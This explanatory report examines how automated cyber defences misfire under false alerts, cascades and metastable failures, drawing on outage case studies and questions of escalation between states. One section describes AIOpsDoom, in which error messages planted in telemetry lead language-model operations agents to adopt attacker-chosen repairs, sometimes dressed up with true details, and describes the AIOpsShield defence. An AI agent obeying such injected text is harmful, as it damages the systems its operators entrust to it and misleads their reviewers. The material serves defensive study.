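Whether a defence should act on an alert depends on how likely the alert is to be real and how much each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the alert is a real attack, Cf the cost of a false response, and Cm the cost of a missed attack. Responding is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its average cost is (1 − p) × Cf. Ignoring the alert is a mistake with probability p, so its average cost is p × Cm. Responding is cheaper when:

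(1 − p) × Cf < p × Cm

Adding p × Cf to both sides gives Cf < p × (Cf + Cm). The defence should therefore respond when:

p > Cf / (Cf + Cm)

Suppose a false response does 1 unit of harm and a missed attack does 9. The defence should then respond when the probability that an alert is real is above 10%. If 20 of 100 alerts are real, that probability is 20% and the defence should respond. If an attacker adds 400 false alerts, only 20 of 500 are real. The probability falls to 4%, and responding does more harm than it prevents. A fixed rule designed for the original 100 alerts would still respond to all 500.

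| Policy | Cost with 100 alerts | Cost with 400 feints added |
|---|---:|---:|
| Respond to every alert | 80 | 480 |
| Ignore every alert | 180 | 180 |

Changing the rule solves only part of the problem. A defence that stops responding cuts its loss from 480 to 180, but that is still more than twice the original 80, and all 20 real attacks go unanswered. Stopping becomes worthwhile above 100 feints, because at 100 feints, 20 of the 200 alerts are real, which is exactly the 10% threshold. Fewer feints still cause false responses, while more lead a defence that follows the formula to ignore the real attacks.

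The defender needs a way to tell real alerts from false ones. Suppose an analyst's check correctly classifies 90% of real alerts and 90% of false ones. After the 400 feints, the defence would wrongly respond to 48 false alerts and miss two real attacks, with losses totalling 66, less than before the flood. But 500 checks at 15 minutes each would take 125 hours, which are hard to find during a flood.

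The formula also treats all alerts alike, but an attacker can choose which accounts to trigger false alerts on. Cf may be 1 for mistakenly locking a typical account but 9 for locking the payroll manager's account on payday, which would raise the threshold from 10% to 50%. A defender who estimates Cf from past accidental false alerts will therefore tend to set the threshold too low for deliberate ones.

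Another assumption is that responding to a real attack costs nothing. Locking an account disrupts its owner's work even if someone really was guessing the password. If a response costs 1 whether or not the attack is real, the defence should act when p exceeds Cf/Cm, which is about 11% here. The difference is small in this example but grows as the two costs get closer.

### When nobody answers in time

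To try to prevent these mistakes, designers can require a person to approve each action. The system can't wait indefinitely for an answer, so they also set a timer and choose what happens when it expires.

Suppose analysts have 30 minutes to decide whether to lock an account. In the earlier example of a three-hour flood that left a backlog of 270 alerts, the wait passes 30 minutes just 20 minutes into the flood. If expired alerts stay in the queue for later review, the wait remains above 30 minutes for nearly 27 hours. Every alert that arrives during that time gets the default action.

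The system could remove alerts from the queue when their timers expire. The analysts could then decide 60 of the 150 alerts that arrived each hour during the flood, and the default would apply to the other 90. They would be deciding every alert in time again within half an hour of the flood's end. But nobody would look at the expired alerts.

A longer timer gives analysts more time to decide, but it also gives an intruder more time if the account stays open in the meantime. Thirty minutes is already longer than the average breakout time CrowdStrike reported.

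An attacker can exploit either default. If the system locks an account when the timer expires, a flood of false alerts can lock out people no analyst would have agreed to lock out. If it leaves the account open, a real attack can continue while its alert waits behind the false ones. The better default can also change during a flood. In the 500-alert example, acting on everything by default leads to a loss of 480 and dismissing everything leads to a loss of 180, although acting led to the smaller loss before the flood.

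Product documentation describes the same dilemma. Microsoft's *Set the account lockout threshold to recommended value* recommends either turning lockout off, which prevents this kind of denial of service, or setting the limit high enough to allow for typing mistakes. Extreme Networks' *Denial of service implications* explains that the company's software exempts certain administrator accounts from lockout, but warns that attackers may try to guess those accounts' passwords instead. If they succeed, the result is probably worse than a lockout, even though locking administrators out during an attack is a serious problem.

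### How repetition leads to stronger responses

Many automated defences move from a milder action to a stronger or wider one (response escalation) as a count rises.

F5's *DNS DDoS Mitigations for Continued Service*, a configuration exercise for the company's network equipment, sets the equipment to detect an attack when one address sends more than 200 DNS queries a second and to start limiting the traffic above 300. If the attack continues for 15 seconds, the equipment adds the address to a list, and a separate rule blocks the address for 60 seconds.

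These steps make sense when a flood really comes from the address in its queries. But most DNS queries are sent without a handshake, so someone else may have forged that address. The forger could then turn a warning into a block by sending more queries.

The same thing can happen when a SOC bases the severity of an incident on the number of alerts. Suppose its rules rate one locked account as low severity, ten as medium and a hundred as critical, and a critical incident shuts down the login server. An attacker who can lock one account can probably lock a hundred. That would trigger the shutdown and lock everyone out, although no single alert would have justified that response.

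The cost formula explains the flaw in this design. Mistakenly shutting down the server does much more harm than mistakenly locking one account, so it should require stronger evidence of an attack. If a false shutdown does as much harm as a missed attack, the threshold is a 50% probability of attack. A high count is strong evidence only if harmless faults and feints rarely produce one, and an attacker can produce any number of feints.

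### False faults and harmful repairs

An attacker who controls what a defence reads may be able to choose its action as well as the timing. *Remote log injection on DenyHosts, Fail2ban and BlockHosts* (Cid, 2007) reported an early example. These three tools read a server's logs and block addresses that repeatedly fail to log in. An attacker could insert text that the tools misread into those logs and make them block any address. DenyHosts could even be made to block the whole internet, including addresses that the owner had marked as safe. Patches were available when Cid announced the flaws.

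Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (USENIX Security 2026), found a similar weakness in language-model agents used for AIOps, or AI for IT operations. When something goes wrong in a computer system, such an agent searches the telemetry for the cause and then proposes or carries out a repair.

The attacker sends requests that are bound to fail and that contain a false explanation of the errors, along with a harmful repair that appears to fix them. Applications usually log errors together with some of what the visitor sent, so this text ends up in the telemetry. Once there are enough errors, they trigger an alert that activates the agent, which then finds the false explanation. The attacker needs no account on the system and no knowledge of how the agent works.

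Pasquini and colleagues built a program, AIOpsDoom, that automates these steps, and tested it on simulated versions of a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking site. More than 100 errors in 60 seconds raised an alert. They combined each service with two kinds of agent, two language models and three harmful repairs: installing software from a source the attacker controlled, returning to an old version with known flaws, and weakening a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times.

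In the 180 trials, the agent adopted the attacker's repair about 90% of the time.

| Part of the experiment | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| Social network | 97% |
| Online shop | 92% |
| Hotel booking site | 82% |
| Agents using GPT-4o | 96% |
| Agents using GPT-4.1 | 84% |

The hotel site was harder to attack because its telemetry recorded less of what visitors sent and often garbled the false explanation. The newer model was better at noticing that the text didn't belong in a log. Both models are old, and current ones may resist the attack better. Even so, the more sophisticated kind of agent running on GPT-4.1 failed in 82.2% of its trials.

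An attack counted as a success if another language model judged that the agent's answer matched the attacker's intended repair. (The researchers checked 20 of these judgements by hand and found no errors.) The success rates therefore measure how often the agent chose the harmful repair, which a company that requires human approval could still reject. But the agents sometimes made the false explanation more convincing by adding true details, such as the exact version of the server software. A busy reviewer might see these details and think the agent had investigated properly.

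Ordinary prompt injection never worked in a smaller test on the social network, which fits Pandey and Bhujang's results for direct orders. The agent recognised it as malicious in 53.6% of runs.

In another 42.9% of those runs, the agent ignored the planted text and gave a diagnosis and repair unrelated to it, usually for the errors the attacker caused. So the false alert often led the agent to propose a repair even when the planted text failed. An unnecessary repair is less dangerous than one the attacker designed, but it can still interrupt a working service.

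The attack didn't need the alert either. In a further test, the agent inspected the system on a schedule and adopted the harmful repair in 11 of 15 runs, all with GPT-4.1 and the more sophisticated kind of agent. Removing the threshold would therefore take away the attacker's control over timing but leave most of the problem in place.

### Hiding visitors' text from the agent

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which removes visitors' text from the telemetry before the agent reads it. Before the agent goes into service, AIOpsShield sends a marker word to every part of the application that accepts input, then searches the telemetry for that word. It uses the results to build templates that identify the fields an outsider can fill in. The three services needed 84, 12 and 132 templates.

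When the agent later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield replaces the text in those fields with labels such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still trace fifty errors to one user. Human operators can still read the original text.

With AIOpsShield in place, none of the repeated attacks succeeded, and the agent completed almost as many ordinary fault-finding runs, 17 of 36 compared with 18 without the protection. But three runs of each of 12 tasks can't rule out a modest loss, and a loss is harder to detect in an agent that already fails half its runs.

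AIOpsShield works only if the initial search finds every field that an outsider can influence. Pasquini and colleagues argue that the owner has an advantage in this search, because the owner can read the application's code and an outsider usually can't. They also recommend checking the templates by hand. AIOpsShield may also miss text in messages without a regular structure, and it can't help if the attacker controls something else the agent relies on, such as one of its tools.

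Two other limits of AIOpsShield matter more for a SOC. It hides what visitors write but doesn't reduce the number of errors they can cause, so an outsider can still trigger the alert that starts the agent. It also relies on visitors' text being of little use in finding faults, whereas in security work that text is often the evidence. An analyst who sees only "User#12" can't tell whether the original was a misspelt name or an attempted attack. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work against SOC agents too, but they tested neither the attack nor the defence in a SOC.

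### Fixed playbooks and learned policies

An attacker who learns which event triggers a playbook can produce that event. A policy that considers more evidence before acting should be harder to exploit this way. *Autonomous Attack Mitigation for Industrial Control Systems* (Mern, Hatch and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches in a simulated industrial network with 33 computers and 50 controllers, the devices that run machinery.

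The playbook responded to single alerts with fixed sequences of actions. The learned policy, trained with reinforcement learning, used alerts and earlier actions to estimate whether each computer was compromised, then chose actions across the whole network. An expert-written policy acted on the same kind of estimates. Each was tested against 100 simulated attacks lasting up to about six months.

| Policy | Controllers offline at the end | Average disruption per hour | Average number of compromised computers |
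|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Learned policy | 0 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| Playbook | 0 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Expert policy using estimates | 5.6 | 0.40 | 0.62 |

The learned policy protected the controllers as well as the playbook did, with nearly 30% less disruption. The expert policy did worse than both even though it had probability estimates, so the results also depended on which action a policy chose in response to them.

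The disruption figures have no natural unit, but rebooting one workstation counted as 0.01. The learned policy's disruption of 0.15 an hour was therefore equivalent to 15 workstation reboots every hour in a network of 33 computers. Few factories would accept that for six months, so the better policy in this comparison may not be usable.

The playbook also did worse than the learned policy when the attacker changed. Against a faster and less cautious attacker, the playbook ended with an average of 0.45 controllers offline, while the learned policy still lost none. When the attacker became better at hiding, both policies eventually failed, but the playbook failed sooner.

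False alerts occurred at random in the simulation, but none of these simulated attackers raised them on purpose. Mern and colleagues also left for future work the task of training the policy against an opponent who adapts to it. The experiment is good evidence that a learned policy can cause less disruption than a simple playbook, but weak evidence that it would resist feints.

Learned policies can also have exploitable patterns. The staffing program that Shah and colleagues attacked handled large batches of extra alerts well but small ones badly until they retrained it. Pasquini and colleagues cite work by Molina-Markham and colleagues and by Burbano and colleagues in which attackers influenced learned defences by altering telemetry. Those attackers already had privileged access to the network, so this threat is narrower than a flood that any outsider can cause.

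Hammar's doctoral thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2024), goes further in allowing for an opponent who adapts. Hammar argues that expert-written rules are slow to produce and prone to error. Hammar instead treats attacker and defender as players in a game and uses simulation to find a response strategy that stops attacks quickly but keeps services running. Some of these strategies still have thresholds, but they apply to the estimated probability of an intrusion, as in the cost formula, and not to a raw count of alerts.

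Hammar then tests the strategies on a virtual copy of the network's key components and uses the results to improve them. This is an advance because earlier systems with a mathematical guarantee of optimal behaviour were supported only by mathematical analysis or simulation. The guarantee still depends on how well the model describes the attacker. If the model was trained on alerts from real intrusions and quiet periods, a flood of feints may resemble an intrusion, and the strategy could act when it shouldn't.

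## How one automated response sets off the next

When an automated defence mistakenly locks an account or disconnects a machine, other programs that depend on it may fail, and their errors can raise new alerts. A cascade is a chain in which one alert or response causes others.

The domain Administrator account controls a whole Windows network. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a design for an autonomous defence, uses it to illustrate threats that may have no safe automatic remedy. Services, scheduled tasks and saved management sessions across the network store the account's password, and administrators need the same account to recover the network.

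Suppose an attacker triggers a single false alert, and the defence responds by blocking this account. The nightly backup and dozens of other programs can't log in, so they keep retrying. A detector may classify this as dozens of internal machines guessing the administrator's password at once, and a playbook might isolate each of them. The services those machines ran then fail too, without further action by the attacker.

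### How far a cascade spreads

A simple model helps to show why some cascades fizzle out and others don't. It is an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose each alert triggers a response with probability p, and each response causes k new alerts. Each alert then leads to b = p × k further alerts on average. If n alerts start the cascade, they cause nb more, which cause nb² more, and so on. As long as b is below 1, the total is:

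n + nb + nb² + … = n / (1 − b)

With 100 initial alerts and two new alerts per response, the result depends heavily on p:

| Chance that an alert triggers a response (p) | b | Total alerts | Total responses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.15 | 0.30 | 143 | 21 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 250 | 75 |
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 1,000 | 450 |
| 0.49 | 0.98 | 5,000 | 2,450 |

Raising p from 0.3 to 0.45 makes the defence 50% more likely to respond to any one alert, but it produces four times as many alerts and six times as many responses. A team that automates a few more playbooks each month might notice little difference for a long time, then see a sudden, large increase in both.

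At b = 1, each round of alerts is on average as large as the one before, so the expected total has no limit. If b is above 1, each round is on average larger than the last. For example, a p of 0.6 gives a b of 1.2, and the tenth round contains about 619 alerts. In practice, the growth stops when the defence has nothing left to block or somebody switches it off.

Because b is an average, chance also affects whether a cascade dies out. With p at 0.6 and exactly two new alerts per response, a cascade that starts from a single alert still has a two-in-three chance of dying out. If it starts from ten alerts, the chance that all ten chains die out is less than 2%. A flood therefore makes a runaway cascade more likely and also makes it start larger.

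An attacker can influence all three numbers. Feints raise n. Overloading the analysts raises p if the default action is to respond. An attacker can influence k by choosing the target. Locking out a typical employee may cause one call to the help desk, while blocking the Administrator account could cause hundreds of failures. Like estimates of the harm from a false response, estimates of k based on past accidents will probably be too low.

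The model's main weakness is that it keeps p and k fixed. A SOC that groups duplicate alerts would lower p as the cascade grew. In other systems, each failure makes the next one more likely.

### Tools that push each other off balance

A metastable failure continues after the shock that started it has passed. The usual example is a retry storm. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated one in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, using a server that could answer 35 requests per time step. Clients sent 30 per step and repeated any request that had gone unanswered for four steps.

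A brief surge in demand leaves some requests waiting. Once more than 20 are waiting, their retries average more than five per step, which exceeds the server's spare capacity. The server also wastes time on retries of requests it has already answered, so new requests wait longer and cause more retries. The simulated system recovered from a small surge, but after a larger one the backlog kept growing even though demand had returned to 30. In the branching model, the larger surge had pushed b from below 1 to above 1.

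An attacker who causes such a surge doesn't have to sustain it. By then, blocking the attacker's address wouldn't help, because the remaining load comes from legitimate clients.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues trace metastable failures to cycles of components in which each would settle down if left alone, but can disturb the next while doing so. A client that retries requests and a server that answers them in order of arrival can form such a cycle, even though each behaviour is sensible on its own. They prove that, under their model's assumptions, a metastable failure can't happen without such a cycle. A cycle doesn't guarantee a failure, because the outcome also depends on the order in which the system does its work. The simulated server could recover if it answered new requests before retries.

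Security tools can form the same kind of cycle even when each one follows its own rules correctly. Suppose an endpoint tool isolates a web server, so a load balancer sends that server's visitors to the remaining servers. A network tool detects the sudden rise in traffic there and starts dropping connections. The visitors' browsers retry, which makes the traffic look even more like an attack.

The proof suggests a practical check in which the owner asks, for each pair of tools, whether an action by one could make matters worse for the other, then looks for loops among the answers. This is much easier than analysing the whole network at once, but it requires knowing how every tool responds, including those that outside companies run.

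Such loops have caused real outages. *CSnake* (2025), which describes a tool for finding them, cites a disruption at Amazon's cloud business on 30 July 2024. When the system lost some nodes, it redistributed their work unevenly, and the uneven load caused it to lose more. *CSnake* argues that an ordinary test, crashing one server under the right workload, would have exposed the problem before deployment.

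Oscillation is another symptom to look for, besides overload. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also studied an incident at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers swung up and down. A defence that repeatedly isolates and reconnects the same machines might look similar.

AI agents don't yet seem good at recognising these loops. *SREGym* (2026), a test of agents that investigate operational faults, included metastable failures that combined a trigger with a hidden limit in the infrastructure. The agents reliably found the trigger, but none identified how it interacted with the limit. Some fixed the problem anyway by correcting a setting and restarting the affected services. In one failed attempt, the agent tried to repair a network rule that didn't exist and never restarted anything.

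Responses can also cascade from one linked AI agent to another. According to the security vendor Tenable (2025), the software-security group OWASP lists cascading failures among the main risks of AI agents because a false signal in one agent can spread to others that rely on it.

### Thirty-seven machines and five people

Most experiments with automated responders take place in abstract simulations. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) instead used a cyber range, a practice network of virtual machines running real operating systems and monitoring software. Their range had 37 machines and simulated employees who sent emails and opened files.

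In each two-hour episode, a program called Lore attacked the network from a machine that the defender could neither monitor nor disconnect. Its "guided" version took the fastest route to the payroll server. The "exploratory" version chose targets more randomly and had more techniques. The defence software checked for new alerts every 30 seconds, and the defender could shut down a machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network.

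Nyberg and colleagues compared four automated defenders over 134 episodes:

- One did nothing.
- A heuristic (a simple hand-written rule) acted against any machine or connection for which it saw an alert.
- A learned policy came from reinforcement learning in a simulator.
- A second learned policy had the same training, except that the simulator added false alerts and hid real ones, each at a rate of 1%.

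Five people with log analysis experience also acted as defenders, three against the guided attacker and two against the exploratory one. They had a monitoring dashboard and could take the same two actions.

At each time step, the defender incurred a cost for every machine the attacker controlled and for every machine it had shut down or blocked. The cost depended on the machine's importance, and a block cost half as much as a shutdown. These are the average costs with simulated employees present, so lower is better:

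| Defender and attacker | Attack cost | Defence cost | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No action, guided | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 |
| Heuristic, guided | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 |
| Learned, guided | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 |
| Learned with false alerts, guided | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 |
| Humans, guided | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 |
| No action, exploratory | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 |
| Heuristic, exploratory | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 |
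| Learned, exploratory | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 |
| Learned with false alerts, exploratory | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 |
| Humans, exploratory | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 |

The heuristic stopped the attacker effectively but badly disrupted the network. Its total cost against the guided attacker was more than three times that of doing nothing. With one time step every 30 seconds, keeping one office computer switched off for the full two-hour episode adds about 1,200 to the defence cost, so a defence cost of 8,046 is equivalent to keeping nearly seven office computers off throughout.

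The plain learned policy caused even more disruption. It responded to alerts on related machines as well as on the affected one, and it had been trained without false alerts. Adding a few false alerts to the simulator cut its total cost against the guided attacker by more than half. Even then, its responses added 4,157 in cost to prevent 1,228 in attack cost.

Ordinary office work caused much of the damage. Against the guided attacker, the heuristic's defence cost was 3,790 without simulated employees and more than twice that with them. Its attack cost rose from 931 to 1,479 when the employees were present. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that the attacker may have gained time while the defender was dealing with false alerts, which came from harmless emails and remote logins. An attacker who deliberately flooded the defender with alerts would want the same effect.

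The exploratory attacker also accidentally created something like feints by scanning office computers it couldn't take over, which raised alerts. The defender could do little in response except block connections to those computers, which added to its costs.

People did better mainly because they intervened less. Their defence costs were far lower than those of any automated defender that took action, and their total against the exploratory attacker was a third of the best automated result. But against the guided attacker, they did slightly worse than the defender that did nothing.

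Five people are too few to rank humans against a carefully tuned policy, and their totals ranged from 2,372 to 3,497. But even the worst total is well under half of the heuristic's average against either attacker. The ranking also depends on the high value the scenario places on keeping machines available, and a company with very sensitive data might have different priorities. Nobody flooded the defenders on purpose, so the results probably understate what a deliberate attacker could achieve.

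### Responses that blind the defence or fail

An appendix to the same study lists things that went wrong along the way, and some of them are as informative as the results.

The first version of the traffic block cut a machine off from every other part of the network, including the part that collected alerts, so the defender could no longer see what happened on the machine. This is dangerous because a machine that stops raising alerts looks as if it has recovered. A triage agent that treats an empty search as a sign that nothing is wrong would make the same mistake.

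The simulated employees could originally switch computers on, so they restarted machines that the defender had shut down. Real employees would do this too if nobody told them why their computer was off. If the restarted machine still has the problem that raised the original alert, the defender shuts it down again. Nyberg and colleagues eventually removed the simulated employees' ability to switch computers on, but it is harder to stop real employees from doing so.

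Some responses never happened, sometimes because the monitoring software's event queues were full. The defence software treated every command as successful and removed a machine from its records after ordering a shutdown, so it could lose track of a machine that was still running. An attacker might deliberately fill such queues with a flood of alerts, although the study did not test this.

Language models can also undermine their own defence. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had a small model defend a simulated company network. It detected the attacker ten times faster than a larger model, but it failed to replace passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. Other defenders in the study did much better, and some stopped the attacker completely.

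A similar loss of visibility affected customers of the security company SentinelOne on 29 May 2025. Creating a new account triggered an old automated control system, which misread differences in the network's settings and restored an empty list of routes. Security teams at many organisations lost access to their consoles for more than six hours, according to SentinelOne (2025), although the software on individual machines kept protecting those machines. A software flaw caused the outage, not an attack. During the outage, analysts could not use the console to examine alerts or reverse a mistaken response.

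### An outage that outlasted its cause

In October 2025, another accident disrupted Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in Virginia for about fourteen and a half hours. Engineers repaired the original fault in less than three hours, but AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* shows how automation prolonged the outage.

It began when one copy of a program that maintains internet addresses overwrote a new set of addresses with an old set, and a second copy then deleted the old set as out of date. This left DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on, with no address in that region.

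One of those services manages the physical servers that run customers' virtual machines. It must regularly renew a lease, a kind of temporary registration, for each server. Leases expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. When DynamoDB came back, the service had so many leases to renew that the attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. It made no progress until engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the service.

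New virtual machines could then start, but their network settings arrived late. Automatic health checks tested some of them too early, marked working equipment as failed, and removed it from service. Sometimes the next check passed and the equipment returned to service, but then a later check failed. This switching overloaded the health-check system and delayed its checks, which triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity. Engineers restored the capacity at 9:36 a.m. by turning off the automatic failover.

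The false alarms triggered responses that made later alarms less reliable. If the checks had been looking for compromised machines instead of faulty ones, this would have been a clear example of a defence isolating its own network.

The failures spread to services that had already recovered once. Failed health checks led to the shutdown of machines behind Lambda, a service that runs customers' programs. Redshift, which stores data for analysis, automatically tried to replace machines when their credentials expired. No replacements were available, so some customers' databases got stuck partway through and became unusable. Staff restored the last of them at 4:05 the next morning, almost 14 hours after the outage officially ended.

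AWS has since promised to limit how much capacity failed health checks can remove, a form of circuit breaker.

### One faulty update, many organisations

A shared supplier can spread a mistake to thousands of organisations in one step, whereas a cascade needs several steps to spread through one network. In the branching model, the supplier case is a single response with a very large k.

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its software on Windows machines new instructions on what suspicious behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that one file contained an error, that a bug in the checking program let it through, and that the file crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports Microsoft's estimate that it had affected about 8.5 million machines by then. The crashes disrupted hospitals, airlines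 and other organisations.

Again, there was no attack. The 8.5 million affected computers were less than 1% of Windows machines, but many did important work. Repairing them took far longer than making the mistake. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the company's Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days later.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its software in stages, but it used a faster process for detection content to keep up with new threats. After the July 2024 outage, it promised to stage those updates as well.

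Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, made a similar mistake on 18 November 2025. Prince (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that a database change doubled the size of a file used to detect bots. The company's systems automatically sent this file to every machine on the network, where it exceeded a size limit and made the traffic software fail.

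The database produced a new file every five minutes, sometimes good and sometimes bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Staff at first suspected a huge denial-of-service attack. They soon found the real cause, but the confusion shows how an accident can set off a security response. A team that acted on the first diagnosis might have started blocking legitimate visitors.

Another outage followed on 5 December, caused by a response to a real threat. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that the company changed a security tool to protect customers from a vulnerability in React, a popular web framework. The change stopped traffic to 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes.

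An attacker might try to cause such an update, for example by planting false evidence in a threat feed, a list of suspicious addresses or files that many organisations use. The allergy attacks of the 2000s did much the same to signature generators. However, none of these three supplier failures began that way, and a false entry in a feed would usually block only the address or file it lists.

### Kott's list of malfunctions

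Cascades are one of several ways in which an organisation's decisions can go wrong under attack. Roque (2018), in *Prediction in Cyber Security*, summarises a list by Kott, who used the term "organisational malfunction" for cases in which an attack makes a decision-making organisation work in ways its designers never intended. Kott drew the examples from military, political and business decisions, but the categories fit automated defences well:

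| Malfunction | What it means | Example in an automated defence |
|---|---|---|
| Tardy decision | Information arrives too late to use | An analyst opens a genuine alert after its timer has expired |
| Low or high threshold | Decisions need too little or too much evidence | The heuristic in the cyber range acts on every alert |
| Excessive timidity or aggressiveness | The reaction is too weak or too strong | A login server shuts down because of locked accounts |
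| Self-reinforcing error | An action makes the original problem worse | Removing healthy equipment overloads the health checks |
| Overload | A component reaches its limit | Retries use up a server's spare capacity |
| Cascading collapse | A bad decision in one part spreads to others | Failed health checks shut down machines behind Lambda |
| Misallocation of authority | The wrong part of the organisation decides | A local tool can isolate a server that everyone uses |
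| Lack of coordination | Decisions conflict | Employees restart machines that the defence shut down |
| Deadlock | Two parts wait for each other | Unblocking an account requires the blocked account |
| Thrashing or livelock | Effort goes into work that achieves nothing | Lease renewals expire before they finish |

The list names malfunctions and makes no predictions, but it helps with planning because the malfunctions need different remedies. More staff might prevent a late decision but can't break a deadlock. One malfunction can also lead to another. When overloaded analysts decide too late, the system takes its default action, which may set off a cascade if it is too aggressive.

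### Has anyone caused a cascade on purpose?

There appears to be no confirmed public case of an attacker deliberately starting a self-sustaining cascade in an automated cyber defence. The campaign against Tor in 2024 came closest.

The attacker forged scans that seemed to come from Tor relays, using some organisations' detection systems to make others suspend the relays. Writing for the Tor Project, gus says the attacker seems to have wanted to get the relays' addresses onto blocklists, and blames some of the damage on people who passed on or acted on complaints without investigating them.

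Some operators still needed their hosting companies to restore their accounts when the Tor Project announced that the source of the attack had gone offline. Operators replying to the announcement reported that forged traffic was continuing, and one said that another provider had just shut down a relay without asking any questions first.

But the chain was short, because a suspended relay didn't cause new complaints about other relays. The attacker had to keep sending packets to cause more suspensions. In the branching model, b was probably close to zero after the second step. The case is good evidence that someone can deliberately turn automated complaints into suspensions, but it doesn't show that the process can keep growing by itself.

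A run of outages in November 2026 affected Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, American air traffic control and the National Security Agency (NSA). The organisations describe ordinary failures, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026), though the list of those affected might make the outages look like a better candidate. Microsoft blamed a software defect combined with a surge in traffic and reduced capacity. A newly installed router flooded the air traffic network with data.

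The NSA's outage is the most relevant, because the US director of national intelligence attributed it to a software patch. Patching is also a defensive response, and there is far more of it now. Microsoft's security release that month fixed 1,235 vulnerabilities, compared with 63 a year earlier, and the research firm VulnCheck attributes most of the growth in published vulnerabilities to AI. Teams that rush to install so many fixes will sometimes break the systems they are protecting.

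Even so, an official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA said in MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026) that the number of outages had risen only "a little bit" compared with the previous 52 weeks. That month's failures drew attention mainly because of whom they affected.

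## Whether automated cyber defence could escalate a conflict between states

When a company's automated defence isolates the wrong server, it mostly harms the company and its customers, but a government whose defence disables the wrong server abroad may have attacked another country. The fear is that automated defences could start conflict escalation, a move by states to more serious hostile acts, before either government had decided to do anything.

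### Actions inside and outside a network

Locking an account, isolating a laptop and refusing traffic from an address all happen within the defender's own network. Other defensive actions reach into someone else's network, such as scanning the computers an attack seems to come from (counter-scanning), disabling the servers that direct it, or retaliating against the state the defender blames. Retaliation is pre-authorised when leaders decide in advance what will trigger it and which actions are allowed.

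The Congressional Research Service (2023) says the American military conducts cyber defence both inside and outside the Defense Department's own network. Under military doctrine, standing orders let defenders isolate or restore machines on military networks, but they need a separate order to act in another network without its owner's permission, partly because some of these actions amount to a use of force. Automating retaliation would therefore require a change in who may authorise it, as well as capable software.

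### What states have automated

The clearest allegation of automated retaliation concerns MonsterMind, an NSA program described by Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who leaked the agency's secrets in 2013. WIRED's *Meet MonsterMind, the NSA Bot That Could Wage Cyberwar Autonomously* (2014) reported that, by his account, the program would look for signs of foreign attacks in internet traffic and block them. According to a WIRED passage quoted in Schneier's *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (2014), programs had done this for decades, but MonsterMind would also "automatically fire back, with no human involvement".

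WIRED described MonsterMind as still in development and said details were scant, while The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* called it a plan. Both reports rely on Snowden's allegations about the project and are not evidence that a working system existed.

The US Army has been more open about its AI agents. Army Cyber Command has been developing them for both defence and attack since April 2026. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that all the agents' work still had a human in the loop (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, 2026). *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised.

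Under Project Griffin, the Army also wants agents that detect and respond to attacks by themselves. In mid-October it was about to choose two companies from 108 submissions. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* reports that the Army had not yet decided which actions such agents may take and would start with its own part of the military network. Griffin is therefore a project for automated defence inside a network.

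Documents reported in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026), however, show the military trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack adversaries. Hackers working for at least one other state have already used something similar. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* describes a campaign, disclosed by the AI company Anthropic in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding agent to automate 80% to 90% of an operation against about thirty targets. But the group was not responding to an attack.

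The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) promises to adopt AI agents that "securely scale network defense and disruption". It also promises not to confine American responses to cyberspace. These promises appear in different parts of the document, and neither is a plan to let software decide when to retaliate.

On this evidence, automated blocking has long been in use, AI agents that defend American military networks work under supervision, and automated retaliation has only been alleged. The American programmes do not show what other states have built, and any government might keep an automated retaliation system secret.

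### From a false alert to an exchange of attacks

Suppose that two rival states, A and B, both allow their defences to act abroad. An exchange that neither government wants could then develop in five steps, each of which needs its own premise:

| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| A detects an attack that seems to come from B | Someone can fake or provoke the signal, or an accident can produce it |
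| The activity crosses a threshold that A set in advance | The rule responds to the activity without establishing who ordered it |
| A's software disables a server in B | A has authorised this without further approval, and the software can get into the server |
| B takes the action for an unprovoked attack | B notices the damage, blames A and doesn't know what set A off |
| B's software strikes back | B has a similar system, and A's action crosses its threshold |

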